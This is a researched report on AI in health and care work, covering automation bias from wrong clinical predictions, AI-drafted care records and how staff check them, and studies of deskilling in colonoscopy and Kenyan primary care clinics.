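To screen flagged patients, nurses must be able to recognise a wrong flag. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested this in an experiment that *npj Digital Medicine* published in June 2025. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

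Each participant assessed ten cases based on real past patients, as if monitoring them remotely. A display showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the participant rated their concern from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for those who were not. Participants worked with four kinds of display:

- the patient data alone
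- the data with an AI prediction, given as a percentage, that the patient would soon need emergency care
- the data with AI annotations that marked relevant information
- the data with both the prediction and the annotations

The researchers chose cases on which the algorithm ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. Participants did 50 to 60 per cent better with accurate predictions than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did more than 100 per cent worse than without AI, which means either that their errors more than doubled or that they became more worried about the stable patients than about the sick ones.

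The annotations had very little influence, though they might have protected participants from wrong predictions, since the marked data sometimes did not support the prediction. Rayo said the indicator, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Participants could have seen from the patient's vital signs that the bar was wrong, but many evidently did not.

The experiment included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience protects people against bad predictions. Participants could not look at the patient, speak to the family or ask a colleague. The researchers decided how often the algorithm was wrong, so the results show how much harm a bad prediction can do but not how common that harm is in a hospital.

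Studies of doctors and other clinicians have found similar results. Sánchez's review covers experiments in which people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a trial in which incorrect advice misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy. Sánchez rates this evidence as weaker than the evidence that AI improves detection in tasks such as breast screening, because the studies are smaller or have design problems. Still, the trained doctors' errors are a reason to doubt that a short course will keep a care worker from being misled.

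Another approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment on the treatment of acute respiratory failure in which 125 clinicians saw inaccurate predictions and 134 had them withheld. Treatment accuracy was 55 per cent with the inaccurate predictions and 62 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. But withholding predictions led to more missed cases among clinicians who had not used AI before. Some may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance.

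### How a good average can hide harm

The CONCERN trial measured the net effect on thousands of patients, while the Ohio State experiment separated cases where the prediction was right from cases where it was wrong. A tool can lower the total number of deaths and still contribute to some. The 133 fewer deaths in the CONCERN group could be 133 lives saved and none lost, or 150 saved and 17 lost because a green icon reassured somebody. The trial can't show which, because nobody knows what would have happened to a particular patient without the score.

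Ohio State's figures can illustrate how this happens. Suppose that a correct prediction improves a person's performance by 55 per cent, a wrong one reduces it by 100 per cent, and *p* is the share of predictions that are correct. Then:

average change = 55 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*)

If the tool is right nine times out of ten, nurses' judgement improves by about 40 per cent on average (49.5 − 10). The average stays positive if the tool is right more than about 65 per cent of the time. A manager who looked only at the average would miss that nurses' judgement was much worse for one patient in ten than it would have been without the tool. These figures come from the best and worst predictions in the experiment, so most real errors would probably do less harm.

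The harm may also fall repeatedly on the same people. A model might regularly underestimate the risk for patients whose normal readings are unusual, or for those who can't describe their symptoms. *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations of machine learning-based interventions*, an editorial on such alerts in critical care, notes that the alerts direct resources towards some patients and away from others. A patient with a low score may wait longer because staff have gone to someone with a high one.

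Human oversight is meant to catch these errors, but it works only if the person's judgement is independent of the tool's. Suppose that a nurse on her own would miss 30 per cent of deteriorating patients and that the software misses 40 per cent, as Epic's new model did with sepsis at the thresholds in the study. If their misses are independent and either can trigger a call for help, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 per cent of these patients. If the nurse simply follows the software, they will miss 40 per cent, more than she would miss alone. In both cases, the hospital's records might show that she reviewed every score.

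Real practice will be somewhere between these extremes. One way to move it towards independence is to ask people to record their own view before they see the prediction. Sánchez describes a similar habit, "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. No study has shown that this proposal improves patients' outcomes, and it would be hard to apply when the prediction is a coloured icon on the first screen staff see after logging in.

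Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) proposes two minimum requirements for testing. Developers should evaluate people and the AI together, and they should include cases where the AI performs badly as well as cases where it performs well. The CONCERN trial met the first requirement on a large scale, but it was not designed to meet the second. The American study of PainChek also did not test what a worker does when the app's category is wrong.

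### From hospitals to care homes

CONCERN's death rate can't be applied directly to care homes. The trial excluded patients who were receiving palliative care or had declined resuscitation, and many care home residents are in one of those groups. Its outcomes also suit hospitals better than care homes. For a frail resident who wants to die at home, a hospital transfer after a red score could be a failure of care, and preventing death may not be the goal.

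The software would also have less data in care homes. Hospital nurses chart many times a day, and CONCERN detects departures from that routine. Care homes generally record vital signs much less often, so an extra check would stand out, but on most days the model would have very few entries. Developers would need to train a new model on care home records and test it in care homes.

In a care home, care workers would supply much of the information. Gleason points out that hospital patient care technicians, who do similar work to nursing assistants, may take a patient's vital signs because they are worried, and that these checks also feed into CONCERN. But in the trial only nurses, doctors and other prescribers saw the score. A technician could help turn an icon red without learning that it had changed, which is close to what Sucharitrak means by an invisible human-in-the-loop. A version for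 care homes would need to include care workers' observations, such as a resident leaving her breakfast or needing more help to stand, and tell the workers what happened as a result.

*Nurses as guardians of time* (2026) argues that continuous observation by nurses could be especially useful for older people, who often show early changes hours or days before they obviously decline. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested CONCERN's approach with care home residents in a trial like the hospital one.

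Existing care home systems tend to use simpler signals. Skilled Nursing News describes a chest-worn monitor that the American operator Trilogy Health Services uses for about 300 residents at high risk of returning to hospital. If a resident's temperature rises two degrees above their baseline and stays there for about an hour, a nurse gets an alert, examines the resident and calls a doctor or other practitioner. The steps after an alert are clear, and a nurse can check the alert with a thermometer.

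Trilogy's chief nursing officer said the monitor had reduced hospitalisations by 60 per cent. The company did not report a comparison group, and it chose residents who were likely to go back to hospital, so regression to the mean could explain some of the fall. The monitor would also miss illnesses that do not raise the temperature, and nurses would still need to notice those without an alert.

In one respect, the Ohio State results are more worrying for care homes than for hospitals, because care workers have less clinical training than most of the participants. A worker who can't interpret vital signs has little basis for rejecting a prediction that rests on them. On the other hand, the participants had only a screen, while a care worker may notice that a man with a low risk score has stopped joking with her. That observation is independent of the software's data, so it can serve as a check.

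A single care home has too few emergencies in a year to measure a model's accuracy, so most providers cannot follow Wong and colleagues' advice to test locally. They could still test how their staff respond to the tool's predictions before using it on residents. Trainers could show nurses and care workers a few past cases, some with deliberately wrong predictions, and see who follows the prediction, who questions it and whether a care worker's objection reaches the nurse.

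## AI that writes care records

A care worker who notices that a resident has stopped joking with her usually writes a note for the rest of the team. AI tools can now draft that note from speech. According to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), 85 British local authorities were using one such tool in 2025, and care homes in Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand have tried similar ones. These tools save time, though probably less than staff think, and how much they save depends on how carefully someone checks the draft.

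### Who relies on a care record

*The digital care convoy* describes how Danish home care workers read a client's record before a visit and write a report afterwards. That report may be all the next worker knows about what the last one saw. If it leaves out that a woman coughed while drinking, the next worker may leave her alone with a cup of tea.

Records also affect what support people get. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, a study of home care for older people in South Korea, Joung, Nam and colleagues point out that social work records help determine who is eligible for help. If a man's record reads "eats with encouragement" when a worker has to put the spoon in his hand, he could lose hours of paid care.

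Safeguarding, the protection of people from abuse and neglect, depends on records because the warning signs may be spread over weeks of entries by different workers. One bruise means little, but four in a month may prompt an investigation. Researchers quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* point out that people also use their records to understand what happened to them and to seek redress.

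### Four steps from speech to record

A worker can dictate a note after giving care or leave a microphone running while she gives it. Both methods involve similar steps, and each step can add its own errors.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A microphone picks up speech | Omission | The resident winces but says nothing |
| Transcript | Software turns sound into words and labels the speakers | Misheard words, mixed-up speakers | "Now pain" becomes "no pain" |
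| Draft note | A language model selects and rewrites what seems relevant | Invented content, wrong inference, omission | "I'll eat later" becomes "refused lunch" |
| Signed record | The worker reads, corrects and approves the draft | Missed errors | She skims the draft because a call bell is ringing |

The third step can hide errors from the second. A misheard word often looks odd in a transcript, which gives the reader a clue to the error. A language model tends to turn the same word into a smooth, plausible sentence, which removes that clue.

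Speech recognition itself is now fairly accurate. *Speaking Of Value*, a Dutch evaluation in nursing homes and home care by Dantuma, van Hoesel and colleagues, found that the software generally got fewer than 5 per cent of words wrong. But this measure counts every word equally. At a 5 per cent error rate, a 60-word note would have three wrong words, and a mistake in "not" can matter much more than one in "the". Errors in numbers are also risky. In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, the neonatal intensive care nurses interviewed worried especially about medicine doses and decimal points.

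Human oversight comes at the last step. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a Taiwanese hospital system in which a nurse must review the draft and trigger the upload before anything enters the record. British councils use the same arrangement, and a social worker who approves a wrong note may face professional or legal consequences.

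### Forty recordings in Austrian nursing homes

*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a tool that researchers at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, designed over 15 months with 24 care workers and 19 nursing home residents. The team recorded four staged care interactions to see whether the idea was feasible, then 40 real ones.

Every summary contained something useful for the care record, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant material, and the language model sometimes drew wrong conclusions from a conversation. The team discovered some requirements, particularly about privacy and autonomy, only when it recorded real care, so a tool that does well in a staged test may still be unsuitable in practice.

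The system also caused tension between care workers and residents, possibly because residents tell workers things that aren't meant for the record. Someone who washes a resident every morning may hear in confidence about family quarrels, money and the fear of dying.

A later version of the system ran for 22 weeks in one care home. Kletter and Koeszegi (2026), in *From Generic to Personalized*, found that its main fault was mixing up the speakers. The microphone on the worker's clothes picked up her voice clearly, but residents often spoke softly, so details of the worker's own life ended up in residents' reports. In eight reports that one care worker later corrected, an average of 27 per cent of the lines contained information about her, and most of those lines blended it with information about the resident.

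The researchers gave the language model a profile of the worker so that it could tell whose details were whose. This cut such mistakes in the eight reports from 15 to 10. But software built the profile from earlier recordings, extracting the worker's marital status, whether she had children and a pet, and signs that she was overworked and exhausted. Some care workers at the home already worried that their organisation could use the recordings to monitor them.

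Two care workers rated 17 reports and judged 76 per cent of the content usable on average. One of the highest ratings, 90 per cent, went to a report that the language model wrote without a transcript because the computer had run out of memory while transcribing. The report made general statements, such as that the resident had no complaints, no pain and no change in mood. The worker who rated it also praised it.

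She had been in the room, so she may have known the statements were true. But the model had no evidence for "no pain", and a nurse who read the report later would take it for an observation.

The workers also changed little in the reports. One judged a report only 40 per cent usable but made only about nine edits per hundred words. Kletter and Koeszegi see a risk of automation bias, but acknowledge the workers may have run out of time. The evidence comes from two people in one home, so it can't show how common this is.

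### How British social workers check

The fullest account of how people check AI notes comes from social workers, qualified professionals who assess people's needs. They do not usually give hands-on care, so care workers may behave differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published the study, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. It covered 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on social care law. In CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, said that most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used AI transcription tools. The rest were with council managers and experts from industry and universities.

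Most interviewees said the tools saved them time. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. A few said they were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years.

They also reported errors. One draft included signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed the claim before it reached the official record. Other drafts got names wrong, or described the weather when the important subject was a child's parents fighting at home. Some mistakes reached the files. Professional Social Work Magazine quotes an interviewee who had seen somebody's remarks about their cat on a child's file.

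Some social workers spent about two minutes checking the draft for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. Nobody thought errors had slipped through in their own work, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. Some social workers therefore probably overestimate how well they check.

The study can't show how often errors occur, because it relied on interviews and the councils mostly measured hours saved. CASCAIDr reports that some councils ban the tools from statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about mental capacity, while others allow them there if the worker reviews the text and the person consents.

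The public seems to accept AI notes if somebody checks them. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026) reports an experiment in which carers in England read a description of a needs assessment. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, described the results in the CELCIS webinar. When the description did not mention that a social worker checked the AI summary, ratings fell sharply on almost every question. When it did, participants were broadly content. They rated the process as more transparent than one with manual notes, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The description said only that a check took place, and the interviews show that a check can take two minutes or an hour.

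### Time savings, measured and remembered

The best measurement of time saved in care homes comes from Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*. They studied 52 registered nurses in 14 German homes before the nurses started using voize, an app that turns dictation into structured entries, and again about eight weeks later. Observers timed whole morning shifts, about 770 hours in total. Documentation time fell by about 28 per cent, from 54 minutes a shift to 39.

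The nurses' estimates of their documentation time fell by 31 minutes, about twice the measured saving of 15 minutes. Much of the evidence for these tools consists of such estimates, so it probably overstates the benefit. People also tend to overestimate how much time records take. Schwabe and colleagues cite earlier research that found documentation takes about 30 per cent of working time, but the 54 minutes they measured are 11 per cent of an eight-hour shift. The 15 minutes saved are about 3 per cent.

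The study had no comparison group, and the observers were employees of voize's developer, although researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin trained them. Nobody audited the notes for accuracy. On a five-point scale, nurses' agreement that records were complete fell from 3.27 to 2.83, and their agreement that records were of high quality fell from 3.38 to 3.03. Both drops could be due to chance once the analysis allows for the number of questions asked.

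However, only 41 per cent of the nurses named the app as their main way of documenting at the second measurement, so a home that switched over completely might save more.

Dantuma and colleagues compared dictation with typing in a controlled test, in which 35 people reported on videos of care. A report took 34 seconds to dictate and 122 to type on a phone, and 43 seconds to dictate and 102 to type on a laptop. In a separate survey of 293 staff, those who had used dictation for longer did not report less work pressure. Staff did write more of their reports straight after giving care and fewer after the end of their shift, which probably helps accuracy because they have less time to forget.

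Social workers write longer documents and may have more to gain. In the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in the Scottish council area of Dumfries and Galloway, said that a pilot had saved staff up to nine hours a week. The council has not yet repeated the working-time study it did before introducing the tool. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 clinical staff at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, where AI-drafted notes fitted the work poorly.

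### What is left after checking

In the German study, nurses spent an average of only 1.5 minutes a shift on reviewing entries. They probably also glanced at the text while dictating, which the observers would have counted as documentation. A more careful check would take longer, and a simple formula shows how much of the saving would remain:

net saving = 14.8 − *n* × *c*

Here 14.8 is the average saving in minutes before statistical adjustment, *n* is the number of notes in a shift and *c* is the extra minutes spent checking each note. The table assumes that the saving stays the same whether a nurse writes 12 notes or 20.

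| Extra checking per note | Net saving with 12 notes | Net saving with 20 notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 min | 14.8 min |
| 15 seconds | 11.8 min | 9.8 min |
| 30 seconds | 8.8 min | 4.8 min |
| 1 minute | 2.8 min | 5.2 min lost |
| 2 minutes | 9.2 min lost | 25.2 min lost |

Extra checking cancels the time saved once it reaches 74 seconds per note with 12 notes, or 44 seconds per note with 20. At 200 words a minute, reading a 100-word note once takes 30 seconds, so a nurse can read every note carefully and still save time. Many notes are shorter, which would make checking quicker.

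These figures apply to dictation, where the worker has just said the words and remembers what she meant. Checking a draft made from a recording of a whole care visit is harder. Comparing the draft with the recording of a 20-minute visit would take at least 20 minutes, far longer than writing the note by hand. In practice the worker compares the draft with her memory, which is least helpful for spotting omissions.

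The same problem arises on a larger scale with council assessments. If an assessment takes two hours to write and the tool halves that, a worker who checks the draft for two minutes saves 58 minutes, and one who checks it for an hour saves nothing. The people who save the most time may therefore be those who check the least, and a manager who judges a pilot by hours saved may reward them.

Professional Social Work Magazine reports that one manager wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that councils should reserve the time AI saves for reviewing drafts. Morgan told the webinar that his council had not introduced the tool to cut costs or raise caseloads.

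### Writing in a second language

Speaking a note instead of typing it could help care workers with limited literacy most. A worker who finds writing difficult may put "ok today" even when she noticed that a resident needed more help to stand. If she can say it aloud, the nurse gets the observation. Sucharitrak notes that American nursing assistants are increasingly immigrants, so many of them may benefit. CASCAIDr reports that disabled and neurodivergent social workers can find the tools transformative. LSE's *Making sure digital care records work for you* (2026), which draws on conversations with 86 people in and around English care services, found that some people struggle to use the record systems themselves.

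The same worker may find it harder to check the result. Many of the care workers Kletter and Koeszegi worked with speak German as a second language. The researchers suggest that these workers see their own German as inferior to the model's and hesitate to change text that already looks polished. When workers did correct the reports, the content improved, but the corrections often introduced spelling and grammar mistakes. A later reader may therefore mistake an accurate correction for an error.

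Bruff pointed out in the webinar that speech recognition can also perform worse for people with strong accents or speech impediments, and for those speaking a second language. The workers who gain most from dictation may therefore get the least accurate drafts and have the most trouble correcting them. Drafts may also be less accurate when a resident's speech is slurred after a stroke.

Some remedies are simple. An app could read the draft aloud, or show it in the worker's first language beside the official version, though the translation could add errors. Kletter and Koeszegi propose that the software occasionally ask the worker a question that makes her think back to the visit, such as whether the resident seemed different from yesterday. This might also catch omissions, which rereading the draft is unlikely to do. The proposal still needs testing, and too many questions would use up the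 time the tool saves. Sucharitrak points out that evaluations of these tools tend to measure time saved rather than accuracy or whether nursing assistants can revise the notes.

### Compared with the notes staff write now

It is fairer to compare AI notes with the notes staff actually write, often late, between other tasks and from memory. Tired workers also leave things out and mix up residents, and nobody counts their errors either. Parker concedes that AI drafts, used responsibly, may be at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes. The four Korean social workers who tried an AI record writer for two weeks told Joung and colleagues that it brought up information they had missed during interviews. The two Austrian care workers also rated the generated reports somewhat better on average than their own.

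The tools can also improve the conversation. A nurse at the New Zealand aged care provider Metlifecare said in a company press release that staff used to split their attention between the resident and the paperwork. Morgan reported that some staff had been spending 30 to 40 per cent of the time in complex meetings taking notes. The German nurses reported fewer interruptions and less time spent on documentation. These are real benefits for people who are short of time, even if the software makes errors.

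The case for using AI to write care records is strongest for short notes that a worker dictates right after giving care and immediately reads back. She knows what happened, the check takes seconds, and the microphone is off while the resident is undressed. The case is weaker for recordings of whole visits, and weakest when a summary of a long conversation is used in a decision about funding or abuse.

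Careful reading of single notes cannot catch every error. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) describes research, also mentioned in Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026), showing that some language models play down women's needs when they summarise English long-term care records. A worker who reads that a woman "manages well with support" may see nothing wrong, because the bias shows only when somebody compares many summaries of women with summaries of men in similar situations. Developers and providers have to do this. They could also check a sample of notes against the recordings each month, but they would then have to keep recordings of intimate care for longer.

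The resident can also check the record. Uniting, an Australian aged care provider, has staff show the client what its AI assistant has written so that the client can check it, according to ADAPT, a technology research firm. A resident with advanced dementia can't do this, and relatives usually were not in the room, so the worker's own reading may be the only check by someone who was there.

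## Whether working with AI weakens or builds skill: colonoscopy and Kenyan clinics

Workers can correct a tool only while they can still judge the task without it. Researchers have measured AI's effect on that ability mainly in specialist doctors who look for growths in the bowel and clinical officers who treat patients in Kenyan clinics. There is almost no such evidence for care workers, so most conclusions about them are inferred from these two groups.

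For years, people published more opinion than data on whether working with AI weakens skill. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, reviewed 22 articles. Six reported interviews, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They distinguish deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", their name for never-skilling. Never-skilling is harder to detect because a person who never learned a skill has no earlier performance to compare with.

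### Four Polish endoscopy centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the live video and marks suspected growths on the screen.

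Four Polish centres installed such software in late 2021 for a trial in which it was switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before installation with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

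In examinations without AI, these doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before the software was installed and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. If the software caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The missed adenomas were probably mostly less dangerous, since the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

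Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when detection software was running. Several of the researchers have received fees from Olympus, which makes the software the centres used, so any commercial bias would probably have favoured the opposite finding.

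### Why a before-and-after comparison can't settle the cause

Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could also have lowered the rate. The most obvious change is that Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 before the AI was installed to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

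The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the result barely changed. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary published by the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the patients probably remained. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, which can strongly affect detection.

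On days when the software was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the 28.4 per cent from before it was introduced. If the doctors had only become dependent on the software, their rate should have held up when they were using it. The lower rate on both kinds of day suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too, although the drop on days with the software is small enough to be due to chance.

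The drop was also very uneven between centres. The rates after installation in this table follow from the published totals.

| Centre | Before installation | After installation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but so might deskilling, because doctors who detect more have more room to decline. Budzyń and colleagues mention both possibilities. The results for individual doctors are ambiguous in the same way. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance.

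A comparison with similar centres that had no AI over the same months would have shown how much of the drop came from the season and the suspension. A randomised trial that gave the software to half the doctors and then tested all of them without it would be better still. In a review, Sánchez classed the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming. Sánchez searched for studies in July and August 2026 and found no other direct study of skill loss, although a Norwegian trial had appeared in June.

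### Norway takes the software away again

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies without the software, then 100 with it, then 100 without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 examinations. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

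The measure differed slightly from the Polish one. It was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

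The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, the group's overall rate seems to have stayed partly raised, mostly because the three doctors with the highest starting rates did more of the examinations, 71 per cent in the last phase compared with 41 per cent in the first. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, this remaining gain disappeared. Three of the seven doctors ended with lower rates than they began with, two with higher rates and two with about the same.

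Experienced doctors did no better with the software, and their performance showed no measurable decline afterwards. Three got better and three got worse. Some doctors disliked the tool's sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less keen to use the tool. Zhou also reports no benefit from the same product at Stanford, where detection was 40.1 per cent with it and 41.8 per cent without.

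The Norwegian trial neither confirms nor refutes the Polish finding. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues reconcile the two results by suggesting that a loss of attention could appear during use and fade afterwards. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a drop in detection confined to those. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate from about 23 to 31 per cent, so a lasting loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains barely possible.

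The lack of change among beginners is harder to interpret. On average, the last phase came 17 months after the first. Trainees often improve over such a period, so an unchanged rate might mean that the software did no harm or that it held back their learning. Telling which would require a comparison group of beginners who never had the software. Some of the seven beginners also did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14.

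Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, in which detection without AI held steady over three years. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster after the software was introduced, and those who found few did not change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called the results a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

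### Kenyan clinics: software that checks a decision

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most of the patients. They have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and unlike care workers, they diagnose and prescribe on their own. But their training is much shorter than a Polish endoscopist's, and they often have no senior colleague to ask.

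Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks what the clinical officer has already written. When she moves from one field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, to the next, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer models have since overtaken. The answer comes back in about three seconds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she may keep her decision. In one case, a red alert led a clinical officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

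Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and staff used it in about 60 per cent of visits.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each clinic. For the others, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown, much as the South Australian camera supplier could have done. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each record came from.

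| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. The reduction is worthwhile, but many errors remain. The raters judged only the written record. Clinical officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can earn a better rating even if the care was the same. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

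Patients did not clearly benefit. In a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

### Did the clinical officers learn?

The most interesting result for skill is that the share of visits with a red alert on a first entry, made before any alert on it appeared, fell in the AI group from 45 per cent at the start to 35 per cent by the end. In the other group, it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. Because the two groups worked in the same clinics over the same weeks, a change in the season or the patients can't easily explain the gap. The Polish study had no such comparison.

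The AI's comment on a patient's history may improve the diagnosis that follows, so the first diagnosis may not be unaided. Korom and colleagues therefore looked at history-taking alone, and the share of red alerts dropped there too.

The software did the scoring, so some clinical officers may also have learned to write what it looks for. Its colours were related to diagnostic errors, which the doctors found in 46 per cent of visits that ended on red and 21 per cent of those that ended on green. Nobody tested the clinical officers after taking the tool away. They may have taken more care because they knew a check was coming, and may stop once the tool is gone.

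Penda also coached its staff extensively. In the first month it gave them only initial training, and they acted on red alerts only slightly more than the comparison group would have done by chance. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic gave advice, and managers told each clinical officer how often she left a red alert unresolved and how she ranked against others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. It is therefore impossible to say how much staff learned from the software and how much from their colleagues.

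Michigan Public (2026) reported a case that shows what learning might look like. A clinical officer named Njeri examined an infant while the tool double-checked her work, and through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day. She has gained a skill only if she listens to the next infant's heart without a reminder.

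### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a team mostly from outside Penda, then ran a trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was patients' health, measured by whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

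Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the other group's. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

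Experts who reviewed 2,000 records again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better decision-making. More precisely, the recorded decisions were better, but the trial could not show that patients benefited.

Of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, 918 contained safe and appropriate advice, but clinical officers followed only 195 in full and 573 in part. The experts thought the clinical officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may explain why staff again left so much advice unused.

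The trial did not measure skill. It included no test without the tool and no count of first attempts over time. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on the software could still erode ability. Penda's earlier rollout of AI Consult ended only four days before the trial began. If some clinical officers in the comparison group had used it in the spring and kept what they learned, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

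### Pointing first or commenting afterwards

The colonoscopy software and AI Consult give their output at different moments, and this may affect what people learn.

| Study | When the software gives its output | Compared with | Tested without AI afterwards? | Effect on unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | While the doctor is looking | The same doctors earlier | Yes, between days with AI | Worse |
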